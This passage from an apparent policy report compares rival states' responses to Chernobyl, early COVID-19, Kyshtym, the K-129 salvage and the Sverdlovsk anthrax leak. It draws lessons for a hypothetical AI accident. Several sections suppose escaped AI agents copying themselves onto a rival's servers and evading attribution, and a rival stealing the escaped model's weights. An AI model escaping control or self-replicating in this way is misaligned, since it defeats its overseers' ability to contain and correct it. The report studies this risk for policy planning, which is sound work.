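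The second proposal was for American diplomats to suggest to the allies that Gorbachev's new openness might be "only just that -- style", and that the allies should judge him by what he did on everything from arms control to human rights. Gorbachev was popular in Western Europe, and his arms proposals were putting pressure on Reagan. The State Department wanted to use the accident both to build a safety regime and to weaken a rival's credibility, and it saw no contradiction in doing so.

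The Soviet Union's rivals exploited the accident only mildly, for several reasons. Washington wanted the summit to focus on terrorism, and the Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986) reported that Shultz did not want Chernobyl to dominate it. The G7 governments also had their own nuclear industries to protect. Japanese diplomatic records described by The Japan Times (2017) show that Japan, the host, worked to soften the summit's statement so that the accident would not discredit nuclear power. The drafters deleted references to "radiation" and to "concerns" about the accident.

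In their 5 May statement (Reagan Library, 1986), the leaders expressed sympathy and offered medical and technical help "as and when requested". They declared that nuclear power, if properly managed, would continue to be used more widely, and that each country was responsible for the safety of its own plants. They also called on Moscow to provide full information urgently. Japan then had the IAEA send the text to every member state as the *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986).

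Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the White House's National Security Council staff, argued for restraint two days later. In *National Security Council Jack Matlock Memo on Strategy for US-Soviet Relations*, Matlock (1986) called Chernobyl a "PR fiasco" for Moscow. In a passage published by the National Security Archive, he believed it had set back the Soviet propaganda campaign in Europe "in a dramatic way", though perhaps not for long. But he advised against exploiting it too much, because European voters might turn against Washington, Gorbachev might feel cornered and negotiate less, and fear of everything nuclear could spread to American missiles. He still saw ways to "capitalize on this indirectly".

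Matlock thought exploitation would gain less than it seemed to promise, not that it would hinder the clean-up or that it was wrong. Van Evera finds the same mistake of expecting too much in leaders who overrate windows of opportunity. Reagan was more optimistic about the American position. According to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1986), he left Tokyo confident that Gorbachev was almost desperate for a summit to repair his image. The two men met in Reykjavik that October, but by then Gorbachev had made no visible concession to save face over Chernobyl.

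### Gorbachev's reply

Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident in a television address on 14 May, 18 days after the explosion. He praised the workers at the plant and said that the worst was over. He accused Western governments and media of an "unrestrained anti-Soviet campaign" and the G7 leaders of using the accident for political ends. He also used it for political ends himself, by extending a Soviet pause in nuclear tests until August and inviting Reagan to discuss a test ban.

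The White House replied the same day that nobody in the US government had tried to "make political capital" out of the tragedy and that its offer of help still stood. The State Department's paper and Matlock's memo show that the denial was false, although the White House was fair in blaming Soviet secrecy for much of the bad reporting. While preparing the reply, one official thought Gorbachev's claim that the Americans had been slow to report their own accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 would be easy to attack. "We have Gorbachev cold on this one," the official noted, recommending that the White House hand out a fact sheet. The government broadcaster VOA took up the point two days later.

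Despite their quarrel, the two sides were close to agreement. Gorbachev had proposed a system for notifying other states of accidents, arrangements for mutual assistance, a special international conference and a stronger IAEA. American diplomats in Moscow recognised several of these ideas as steps that Western governments had urged on him. They thought that presenting them as Soviet ideas made them easier to accept in the Soviet Union. White House staff considered pointing out publicly how closely his proposals resembled those of the Tokyo summit, but instead wrote in their statement that the proposals deserved "the most serious consideration". Letting a rival take the credit did them no harm and probably made the treaties easier to negotiate.

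### The two conventions

Government experts drafted two treaties in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August 1986. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed them that day. The notification convention came into force on 27 October and the assistance convention on 26 February 1987. This was very fast for rivals in an arms race. It helped that the experts could start from the IAEA's guidelines and that neither treaty limited what a state could build.

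The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must tell them what happened, when and where, then pass on the information they need to limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the amount and type of material released, and the weather. Each party must also name a contact point to receive warnings.

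The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets a state ask any other party for help, wherever the accident began. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. The treaty also settles matters that would otherwise delay help. The requesting state directs the work on its territory, the two sides agree on who pays, and foreign teams receive legal protection. Helpers must not disclose confidential information.

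Neither treaty would have forced Moscow to accept Ridgway's offer, because neither requires a state to ask for help or give it. The duty to notify is stronger, but the state where the accident happens decides whether a release is serious enough to report, and the treaty sets no penalty for failing to report it. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was the source, and no government has accepted responsibility.

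Telling others that an accident has happened is also easier than telling them why. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) includes Politburo records from July 1986 in which the head of the Soviet investigation called Chernobyl's type of reactor "potentially dangerous". At an IAEA meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists impressed their Western colleagues with a long, detailed account but put most of the blame on the operators. More than a dozen reactors of the same type were then running. The design flaw was the most important thing to disclose to prevent another accident, and also the most embarrassing.

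### Paying for the shelter

Soviet workers enclosed the ruined reactor in steel and concrete by the end of November 1986, without Western money. They built this "sarcophagus" in a hurry, and it soon began to deteriorate. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the structure but could not afford to replace it.

The G7 and the European Commission agreed with Ukraine in 1995 that it would close the plant's remaining reactors by 2000. In 1997 they backed a plan for a new shelter, paid for through a fund at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. More than 40 countries contributed. The European Union and the United States were among the largest donors, Russia paid a smaller share, and the bank added its own money. Engineers slid the shelter, a steel arch over 100 metres high, over the old structure in November 2016 and handed it over to Ukraine in 2019. The arch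 cost about €1.5 billion, within a programme of about €2.1 billion.

The arch shows that states will spend heavily on another country's accident, but it is poor evidence of how rivals behave. By the time the G7 paid, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Ukraine was a partner they wanted to support. In return, Ukraine shut down the last reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000. In February 2025, during Russia's war against Ukraine, a drone tore a hole in the arch. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it.

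### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chernobyl supports the idea that a government can offer help and exploit an accident at the same time. The exploitation was mostly talk, and statements made in Tokyo did not prevent Soviet crews from working at the reactor. An AI accident would differ in ways that affect both whether rivals help and whether they exploit it.

Other countries learned of the accident by detecting its radiation. As Shultz observed on 1 May, a government can suppress news but not radioactivity. Any country with a detector could measure the fallout and use weather data to trace it to its source. Nobody thought the Soviet Union was attacking Sweden. Escaped AI agents would be harder to trace, so the state they came from could deny responsibility for longer than the few hours Moscow did. A duty to notify other states would therefore be more useful for AI than it was for reactors,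 but also harder to enforce.

The reactor also stayed in one place, so the Soviet Union had legal authority over the whole source of the accident. It had enough soldiers and helicopters to deal with it, too. Foreign governments could only advise, treat patients and measure the fallout on their own territory. If AI agents had copied themselves to servers in a rival's territory, the rival's help would be much more valuable than anything Washington could have done for Moscow in May 1986, and refusing it would be riskier.

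Western governments had an interest in maintaining confidence in nuclear power, which restrained their response. China's AI companies would have a similar reason not to frighten people about AI in general after an American accident. They might still gain by arguing that only American systems were unsafe, much as Shultz contrasted Chernobyl with the "extraordinary safety record" of American reactors.

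The Chernobyl comparison is weakest on theft. American intelligence used the accident to learn about the Soviet Union, including how much generating capacity the country would lose if it closed all 15 remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, which the CIA put at 15,500 megawatts. But the West had no use for the reactor itself. Western reactors followed different designs, usually with a containment structure that Chernobyl lacked, and the accident had just shown how dangerous the Soviet design was. Washington therefore never faced a temptation comparable to stealing a leading AI model's weights. Its mild response to Chernobyl is weak evidence of how a government would behave if it did face one.

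## How did the United States and China treat each other in early COVID-19?

The United States and China began 2020 with offers of help and public thanks, but by May each was accusing the other of lying about the pandemic. In one respect COVID-19 is closer than Chernobyl to a severe AI accident, because most of the harm fell outside the country where the virus was first found. Each government also had to decide how to respond to a crisis in the other's country, the United States in January and February and China from March.

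Scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute whether the virus reached people from animals or from a laboratory, so we don't know whether the pandemic began with an accident. Either way, both governments had to decide what to do once people in Wuhan fell ill.

### The offers Beijing didn't take up

The United States received its first direct warning through a professional contact. On 3 January, Gao Fu, head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told his American counterpart, Robert Redfield, about a pneumonia outbreak in Wuhan. China later counted this as the first of 30 briefings it gave the US government by 3 February, according to *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress.

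The formal system worked less well. The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Instead, WHO headquarters learned of the outbreak on 31 December from ProMED, an American disease-alert service that had posted a translated Chinese news story. It then had to ask Beijing to confirm the report.

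Robert Redfield, director of the US CDC, emailed his Chinese counterpart, George Gao, on 4 January 2020, offering to send specialists in laboratory work and respiratory disease. Two days later he and Alex Azar, the US health secretary, repeated the offer in an official letter, and on 27 January Azar raised it by phone with China's health minister. Neither government has disclosed what China replied, but no US CDC team went to China.

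The offer would have served American interests too. Azar wanted to know how easily the disease spread, how long symptoms took to appear and whether people without symptoms could pass it on. Redfield complained that Chinese scientists had reported cases of this but hadn't let his agency review the data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*.

Local officials had reasons to keep foreign experts away. Wuhan's health commission reported no new infections between 3 and 16 January, while the city and then the province held their annual political meetings. Police had reprimanded people, including the doctor Li Wenliang, for "spreading rumors" about the disease. China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people, or that medical staff had caught it, until 20 January. Foreign epidemiologists visiting the hospitals would probably have noticed both.

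Declining official American help may have hurt China more than it hurt the Soviet Union at Chernobyl, where the loss was small. The known outbreak was still small in early January, and outside specialists might have led China to admit sooner that people were infecting each other. About five million people left Wuhan before the city closed its transport links on 23 January.

### What scientists shared

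The most useful information to leave China in January 2020 was the virus's genome, which a team of scientists released before their government did. Yong-zhen Zhang's group at Fudan University in Shanghai sequenced the virus on 5 January. On 11 January the Australian virologist Edward Holmes posted the sequence for the group on an open website. China's CDC and two other Chinese teams released their own sequences later that day.

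Other Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus earlier, including a commercial company by the end of December and the Wuhan Institute of Virology by 2 January. But on 3 January the National Health Commission reportedly ordered institutions not to publish about the disease and to hand over or destroy their samples. The day after Zhang's group published, Shanghai's health authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification". They gave no reason, and nobody has established that the publication was the cause.

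Researchers abroad began using the sequence within days, and they didn't need a diplomatic agreement or a presence in Wuhan to do so. A laboratory in Berlin used it to finish a diagnostic test that the WHO then circulated. By 13 January the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

Governments kept more control over physical samples. The WHO was still asking China to share biological material on 28 January, and on 25 April the State Department said that, to its knowledge, China had shared no virus or clinical samples. Politics later restricted scientific work on both sides. In April the National Institutes of Health ended a grant supporting research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Chinese universities told staff to seek official approval before publishing on the virus's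 origin.

In an AI accident, the equivalent of the viral genome might be a description of the escaped agents' code and the flaws they use to break in. Engineers could copy it for free and use it to defend their own networks. They might also release it before their superiors decided whether to, but Zhang's experience suggests that doing so would be personally risky.

### The WHO mission

Beijing did accept American experts as part of an international team. On 28 January, Xi Jinping and the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed that the WHO would send specialists. Azar heard the news during a press conference and welcomed it, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

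The visit took almost three weeks to begin. On 7 February Azar said he had 13 Americans ready for a team of 25. On 13 February Larry Kudlow, the president's economic adviser, complained that Beijing still hadn't invited the Americans in, according to another South China Morning Post report. The mission started on 16 February and included two US government scientists, Weigong Zhou of the CDC and Clifford Lane of the National Institutes of Health. A Chinese official and a WHO official co-led it, and its 25 experts also came from Germany, Japan, Korea, Nigeria, Russia and Singapore, according to China Daily's *Report of the WHO-China Joint Mission on Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020).

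The WHO (2020) wrote in the mission's report that the goal was to "rapidly inform" planning inside and outside China. Emails obtained by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know show that the report went to dozens of offices at the U.S. CDC. The same group's *Emails raise questions about China's sway over first WHO mission on COVID-19* notes that only selected members visited Wuhan, for two days, and that the White House had "deep concerns" about Chinese pressure on the mission's work.

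The Chinese government cooperated on its own terms, after the virus had reached more than 20 countries. It left a direct American offer unanswered for weeks but later let US government scientists in under the WHO's name. The Soviet government made a similar choice in 1986, when it turned down official help and accepted a privately funded American doctor. After an AI accident, an international body that could send a mixed team might get specialists in where a rival government could not.

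### Masks and a disputed pledge

American supplies reached China in February, but most did not come from the American government. The State Department announced on 7 February that it had helped transport nearly 17.8 tons of donated masks, gowns, respirators and other materials. McCarthy (2020) confirmed in *Yes, US shipped donated personal protective equipment to China in February* that the donors were private groups, including the charity Samaritan's Purse and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

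Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also promised up to $100 million for "China and other countries" on the same day, and the two governments later argued about this money. On 20 March the Chinese spokeswoman Hua Chunying wrote on Twitter that "we haven't received $1 from the U.S. government", as the state broadcaster CGTN (2020) reported. The State Department told McCarthy that it had fulfilled the pledge. Both statements could be true, because Pompeo never specified China's share. The first delivery was goggles and gowns for Laos, according to the People's Army Newspaper's *U.S. provides medical supplies for Laos* (2020).

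Washington prepared a government shipment for China, but slowly. On 11 March, nearly five weeks after Pompeo's promise, the US aid agency told Beijing that masks and protective clothing were ready. By then, new infections had fallen sharply in China and risen sharply in other countries. *US asked to assist others after China controls pay off* (Wang and Zhou, 2020) reports that China suggested the Americans help others instead.

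Even the donated masks became a political liability in the United States. By late March American nurses were short of protective equipment, and Democratic politicians and social media users attacked the Trump administration for sending some to China. Pompeo defended the shipment as an effort to contain the virus there. That argument was reasonable in February, when the United States had only a handful of known cases, but unpopular by the end of March. Politico reported on 31 March that the White House task force had frozen coronavirus aid amid the backlash.

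### Ross's remark and the travel restrictions

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross openly said that the United States could gain from China's outbreak. On 30 January, he told Fox Business that it gave companies another reason to reconsider their supply chains, and that he thought it would "help to accelerate the return of jobs to North America". He had begun by expressing sympathy for the victims and saying he didn't want to talk about a "victory lap" (Axios, *Wilbur Ross*, 2020).

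Ross's televised remark showed relative-gains thinking, but it is weak evidence of exploitation because he was predicting what companies would do and announced no policy to take advantage of the outbreak. The remark did some diplomatic harm. Asked about it and other American comments, Hua replied that "a friend in need is a friend indeed" and that the American response was "certainly not a gesture of goodwill", according to China Daily's *FM spokesperson's comments on US remarks* (2020).

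On 31 January, just after the WHO advised against restricting travel, Trump suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days. At a White House briefing that day, officials justified the decision on public-health grounds. Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease scientist, said people without symptoms could transmit the virus, which would make airport screening very hard. Azar said the measures complemented China's own work, and Deputy Secretary of State Steve Biegun offered technical assistance and supplies.

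Hua Chunying, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, treated the American response as hostile. On 3 February she said the United States had given no substantive help but had been the first to pull consular staff out of Wuhan and the first to announce a comprehensive entry ban on Chinese citizens. In the original text published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2020), she compared the 11 confirmed American cases with the 19 million Americans infected in that winter's flu season. *China hopes US provides vowed help with outbreak soon* (Wang, 2020) reports that the next day she hoped the promised American help would arrive soon. She didn't explain why the CDC's experts were still waiting for an invitation.

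The US travel restrictions look more like self-protection than an attempt to exploit China's outbreak. They exempted American citizens, permanent residents and most of their immediate relatives. These exemptions made the restrictions less effective at keeping the virus out, but they are hard to reconcile with a plan to isolate China. China took a similar step in late March, when it barred nearly all foreigners from entering because it feared importing the virus.

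### The argument over blame

Trump at first praised China's response to the outbreak. On 24 January, nine days after the two countries signed a trade deal, he thanked Xi on Twitter and commended China's "efforts and transparency". As late as 7 February, he described a "very good conversation" with Xi and predicted that China would succeed.

The tone changed in March. On 12 March the Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian suggested, without evidence, that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus" a few days later. China also expelled journalists from three American newspapers that month, after Washington limited how many Chinese citizens could work for Chinese state media in the United States.

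A phone call between the leaders in late March brought a short truce. Hua, quoted in The Mining Journal's *Virus challenges remain in China* (2020), asked American officials on 31 March to act "in the spirit of the two heads of states' call". Two weeks later, Trump suspended American funding for the WHO, which he accused of covering up the crisis. China then promised the WHO $30 million on top of an earlier $20 million. Axios' *China pledges additional $30 million for World Health Organization* (2020) notes that critics of the suspension had expected it to increase Chinese influence. In May, Xi pledged $2 billion over two years for the international response, and Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO.

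American claims about the virus's origin went further than the findings of American intelligence. On 30 April the US intelligence community said it agreed with the scientific consensus that the virus was not man-made or genetically modified, and that it was still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. Three days later Pompeo told ABC News that the best experts seemed to think the virus was man-made. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, he said he agreed with the intelligence community. Chinese state television asked Hua about the contradiction at a Chinese Foreign Ministry press conference (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on May 7, 2020*, 2020).

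Domestic politics probably explains much of this. Both governments had made serious mistakes and found it useful to blame each other. In April the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee sent candidates a memo advising them to answer criticism of Trump's handling of the virus by attacking China.

### How China used its recovery

By early April the United States had more than 200,000 confirmed cases, and China produced much of the protective equipment Americans needed. Chinese officials said the country had exported almost 3.9 billion masks between 1 March and 4 April.

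China's government gave the United States little direct aid, according to the University of Alberta's *China's Global Aid Blitz and "Mask Diplomacy"* (2020). The foundations of businessman Jack Ma and his company, Alibaba, donated supplies, and American buyers purchased very large quantities. The White House arranged cargo flights to bring these purchases from China, and the owners of the New England Patriots football team sent its plane to collect 1.2 million masks.

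China could have done the United States real harm by restricting medical exports. In early March, the state news agency Xinhua republished a commentary saying that such restrictions would sink the United States into a "sea" of coronavirus. China never banned these exports. On 31 March it tightened its certification rules for them, which delayed some shipments to American buyers. But several European governments had just complained about faulty Chinese tests and masks, so the rules had an innocent explanation, and China relaxed them within a month.

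Both governments kept medical supplies for themselves when supplies were short. In January, Chinese officials redirected about 50,000 sets of protective equipment a day from export to domestic use and bought more abroad. The US Department of Homeland Security later accused China of hiding the outbreak's severity so that it could stock up. In April, Trump restricted American exports of masks and gloves. Sharing masks, unlike sharing a genome, leaves a country with fewer for itself. The same would be true of sharing emergency specialists after an AI accident if both countries' networks were under attack.

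The most serious accusation of exploitation concerned espionage. On 13 May the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency warned that hackers linked to China were trying to steal research on vaccines and treatments. China denied it. In July American prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens with a long hacking campaign, partly on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. The two men had allegedly looked for weaknesses at companies working on vaccines and tests, but prosecutors did not accuse them of stealing a vaccine. The case is the pandemic's closest parallel to the theft of model weights, and it suggests that a state may sell masks to a rival and still try to steal from its laboratories.

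### Did China use the pandemic for territorial gain?

American officials accused China of exploiting the pandemic on a larger scale. On 6 April, after a Chinese coast guard ship sank a Vietnamese fishing boat near the disputed Paracel Islands, the State Department told Beijing to "stop exploiting the distraction or vulnerability of other states". Later that month, China created two administrative districts to govern the islands it claims in the South China Sea and sent a survey ship close to a drilling vessel working for Malaysia. Meanwhile, an outbreak kept the US aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* in port in Guam.

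China had been behaving this way for years before the pandemic, although the timing looks suspicious. It had run a similar survey in waters claimed by Vietnam for several months in 2019, and the dispute over the Malaysian drilling began before the virus was known. The US Navy also remained active in the area. American warships sailed near the drilling vessel in April 2020 and challenged Chinese claims at sea, and two carriers exercised there in July.

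Chinese and Indian troops brawled on their shared border in early May, and on 15 June a fight in the Galwan Valley killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese. India had reportedly postponed military exercises in the region because of its own epidemic, and this may have given Chinese troops an opportunity. But China also had older grievances, because India had finished a strategic road near the border in 2019 and had reorganised the administration of Ladakh, part of which China claims.

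Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong on 30 June. The pandemic made this easier, because limits on public gatherings gave the police grounds to ban protests, including the annual vigil for the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. But the decision had deeper causes that predated the pandemic. Hong Kong had huge protests in 2019. That October, the Communist Party's leadership promised stronger national security laws there, and in November pro-democracy candidates won the city's district elections.

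The case for opportunism rests more on the timing of China's actions than on their aims, because in all three places China was pursuing goals it had held before the pandemic. The virus may have persuaded it to act sooner or more boldly. Beijing may also have acted because it felt weak. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel has found that China has tended to use force in territorial disputes when it thought its position was deteriorating. A government facing a damaged economy and foreign criticism might have wanted to show that it could resist pressure.

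China's gains were mixed. It secured control of Hong Kong, but the United States responded with sanctions. Its troops kept Indian patrols out of some disputed areas until a deal in October 2024, but the border clash moved India closer to the United States. If Chinese leaders saw an opportunity in 2020, it was probably more limited at the Indian border than it looked.

### Why shared danger brought so little cooperation

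A state should be more interested in helping a rival contain a crisis the more harm it expects from the spillover. But in 2020 the United States was most generous to China in public in early February, when it had only about a dozen confirmed cases, and most hostile when tens of thousands of Americans had died.

Part of the reason is that the danger to the United States became clear too late. In January, American help might have slowed the outbreak in Wuhan, but American officials were telling the public that the risk was low. By the time the danger was obvious, the virus was spreading inside the United States, and nothing China did in Wuhan could have stopped it. The two governments were left to divide scarce equipment and responsibility for the deaths, and on both, one side's gain was largely the other's loss.

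Another explanation is that the relationship was already bad. The two countries had been fighting a trade war since 2018, and officials on both sides expected the worst of each other. It is impossible to tell from the pandemic how much of the quarrel the virus caused, but a common threat that was killing people in both countries was not enough to overcome the hostility.

Cooperation between the United States and China survived best where it needed little political approval. Scientists exchanged viral sequences, companies sold masks, and health officials who already knew each other talked by phone. An AI accident could spread much faster than the virus did, perhaps reaching the rival's networks within hours. The rival might then recognize the danger while its help could still matter, or there might be no time to arrange any help the two governments hadn't already agreed on.

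## What do other disasters between rivals show?

Rivals have responded to each other's disasters with silence, theft, accusation and rescue. The danger they faced themselves only partly explains why their responses differed. All six cases in the table began in the Soviet Union or its successor states, and the responding states were the United States or its allies.

| Case | What the rival knew | What it could gain | Spillover it faced | What it did |
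|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion at a nuclear plant near Kyshtym, 1957 | Rumours from 1958, with conflicting dates and causes | Propaganda, safety lessons | Almost none | Kept quiet |
| Loss of the submarine K-129, 1968 | Where the wreck lay, which Moscow did not know | Codes, missiles, warheads | None | Raised part of it in secret |
| Anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Reports of an epidemic near a military laboratory, months later | Evidence of a broken treaty | None | Accused Moscow in public |
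| Loss of the submarine *Kursk*, 2000 | That explosions had occurred, on the same day | Goodwill, a close look at a modern submarine | Little, unless the reactors leaked | Offered help, which Moscow accepted late |
| Trapped mini-submarine AS-28, 2005 | What Russia said when it asked for help | Goodwill | None | Sent rescuers at once |
| Poorly guarded nuclear weapons, from 1991 | A good deal, partly from the new governments | Fewer weapons aimed at it | Potentially enormous | Paid to secure and destroy them |

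### Silence about Kyshtym

Mayak, a secret plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Ural Mountains, made plutonium for Soviet bombs. In September 1957 the cooling system of one of its waste tanks failed and nobody noticed. The waste heated up and exploded, bursting the tank's 160-ton concrete cover. Thomas Rabl wrote for the Environment & Society Portal in 2012 that the explosion contaminated 20,000 square kilometres, where 270,000 people lived. Soviet officials evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages without saying why. They first admitted the explosion in June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

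The CIA heard about the accident within eight months. In May 1958 it recorded that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently mentioned an accidental atomic explosion, which they said had killed several score people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later released this and other CIA reports in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. According to a 1959 report, shops in a nearby town had closed as a precaution against radiation, and a few leading citizens had angered everyone else by wearing radiation counters that others couldn't get. According to another, from 1961, villagers had moved to new houses with only the clothes they were wearing, and their old villages had burned.

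Rabl argues that the CIA clearly understood what had happened by 1960. He believes it kept quiet to protect the image of the nuclear industry and to avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant. The released reports support only part of this. They describe a contaminated region convincingly, but the agency's sources dated the accident to the winter of 1957, March 1958 or the spring of 1958. One described a second explosion in 1961 that covered the trees in red dust. The source for the 1961 report on the villages couldn't tell whether the explosion had been nuclear or chemical. The CIA withheld 15 other documents, so it may have known more.

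The best evidence about motive dates from two decades later. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet geneticist, described the accident in a British magazine. An American citizens' group then obtained 14 CIA documents and accused the agency of hiding the disaster for nearly 20 years, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (1977). The agency's nuclear advisers suggested publishing an account to correct exaggerated stories. A science official recommended against it in the CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director. The official warned that the CIA might "get caught in the middle of this one" because Americans were arguing fiercely about nuclear power and radioactive waste.

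That memo supports Rabl's explanation for 1978, but it doesn't explain why the CIA said nothing in 1958. The agency had simpler reasons then. It needed to protect its informants, it was unsure of the facts, and the radiation wasn't reaching the United States. Washington also couldn't have offered much help with an accident that Moscow denied. In the late 1970s, American nuclear safety experts visiting the Soviet Union showed their hosts a *New York Times* article about the accident, and the hosts still said they knew nothing about it.

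American experts also drew the wrong conclusion. The CIA memo called an explosion of stored waste "a scientifically incredible event". The Energy Department told Congress in 1978 that it had known of the accident for some time but that its safety analysts couldn't conceive of a credible accident of that kind. Four years later, *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, still blamed the dead landscape on years of Soviet carelessness, citing radioactive cooling water in the local river and acid fumes from the plant's chimney. The river was badly contaminated, but stored waste had also exploded.

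The United States had a practical reason to find out what had gone wrong at Mayak, apart from any wish to help or embarrass Moscow, because it stored its own liquid waste in large underground tanks at Hanford. A government that keeps quiet about a rival's AI accident could repeat the rival's mistake, especially if its own laboratories rely on the safeguard that failed.

### Stealing from the K-129

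Unlike the Chernobyl reactor, the Soviet submarine K-129 contained something that Washington wanted to steal. It carried three nuclear missiles, meant for targets on the American west coast in a war. In March 1968 it sank with its whole crew about 1,560 miles northwest of Hawaii. Soviet ships searched for it without success. The US Navy worked out its position from underwater listening devices, but Washington didn't tell Moscow.

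The CIA decided to lift the wreck from a depth of 16,500 feet. *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton 2010) describes the plan, drawing on a declassified history that a participant wrote for the agency. Engineers would pass a sling around the 1,750-ton submarine and winch it up into a specially built ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. The businessman Howard Hughes lent his name to the cover story that the ship would mine the seabed. Senior intelligence officials at first gave the project a 10 percent chance of success. Later reports put its cost at up to $500 million in 1974 dollars. With those odds and the highest cost estimate, the submarine would have had to be worth $5 billion to justify the attempt, leaving aside the value of a partial success.

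The United States continued the project because of the intelligence it hoped to gain. William Colby, in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the United States Intelligence Board*, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that recovering the submarine's code materials "would represent a major milestone" against Soviet naval forces. But in 1972 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy and two senior defence intelligence officials all recommended cancelling the project. They cited the cost and the political risk, and thought the CIA was overestimating what it would learn. Nixon ordered the project to continue.

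Improving relations with Moscow affected the mission's timing more than the decision to go ahead. Nixon approved the mission in June 1974 on condition that the ship wait until he had returned from a summit in Moscow. He left Moscow on 3 July, and the ship reached the wreck the next day. For almost two weeks, two Soviet naval vessels watched it work without realising what it was doing. The Americans stacked crates on the helicopter deck to stop Soviet sailors from landing, and prepared to destroy secret material if anyone boarded.

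Most of the submarine broke away during the lift. The journalists Sherry Sontag and Christopher Drew, whom Aid and colleagues cite, reported that the CIA recovered only a 38-foot section from the front, while the missiles and codebooks fell back to the seabed. A Russian panel later concluded that the recovered section had held at least two nuclear torpedoes. People still disagree about how valuable the mission was. Navy officials told the reporter Seymour Hersh that it had failed, but the Navy had favoured exploring the wreck with a small submersible instead. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger told President Ford that the recovered part was so significant that officials had planned a second mission. In *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the CIA still counts the project among its "greatest intelligence coups".

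Press coverage ended the plan for a second mission. A Los Angeles newspaper published the first story in February 1975, within two days of Ford approving the preparations, and fuller reports followed in March. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to admit the basic facts, but CIA director Colby persuaded Ford to say nothing, because an admission would put Moscow under "pressure to respond". He remembered that President Eisenhower had made a crisis worse in 1960 by admitting that an American spy plane had flown over the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders protested privately and sent ships to guard the site. Invention & Technology's *Top Secret* quotes a Soviet naval officer's warning: "If you go back there it would mean war."

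The salvage suggests that a government may take a large risk for a rival's secrets even when relations between the two countries are good. Nixon went ahead although officials doubted the secrets' value. Stealing an AI model would be more worrying in two ways. First, a spy might copy model weights in hours, whereas raising the wreck took six years and a purpose-built ship. Second, the salvage couldn't make the accident worse, because the submarine's crew had died long before the Americans arrived, but thieves who copied an escaped model would be interfering with an accident that was still going on.

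### Accusation over Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so the leak was evidence that it had broken the treaty. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on infected meat.

American intelligence agencies gathered reports of the outbreak over the following months. In March 1980 the US government asked the Soviet government for an explanation and made its suspicions public almost immediately, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva to review it. The timing gave the accusation more force. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan three months earlier, and the US government was looking for ways to put pressure on it. The outbreak was long over, so publicity couldn't interfere with treating the victims, and it had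 never endangered Americans.

The accusation was correct, but proving it took more than a decade. For much of the 1980s, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the CIA on the case, considered the Soviet story about meat plausible. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, conceded in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the victims had been. In a 1994 article in *Science*, he and his colleagues reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind from the laboratory, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

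Public blame may have been the right response to a broken treaty, but it didn't end the programme. According to Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, the military shifted its anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan. An AI accident could similarly expose a project that a government had promised not to run. That government would then have both the project and the accident to hide, and its rival would have a legitimate reason to publicise an accident it also wanted to exploit.

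### The *Kursk* and the AS-28

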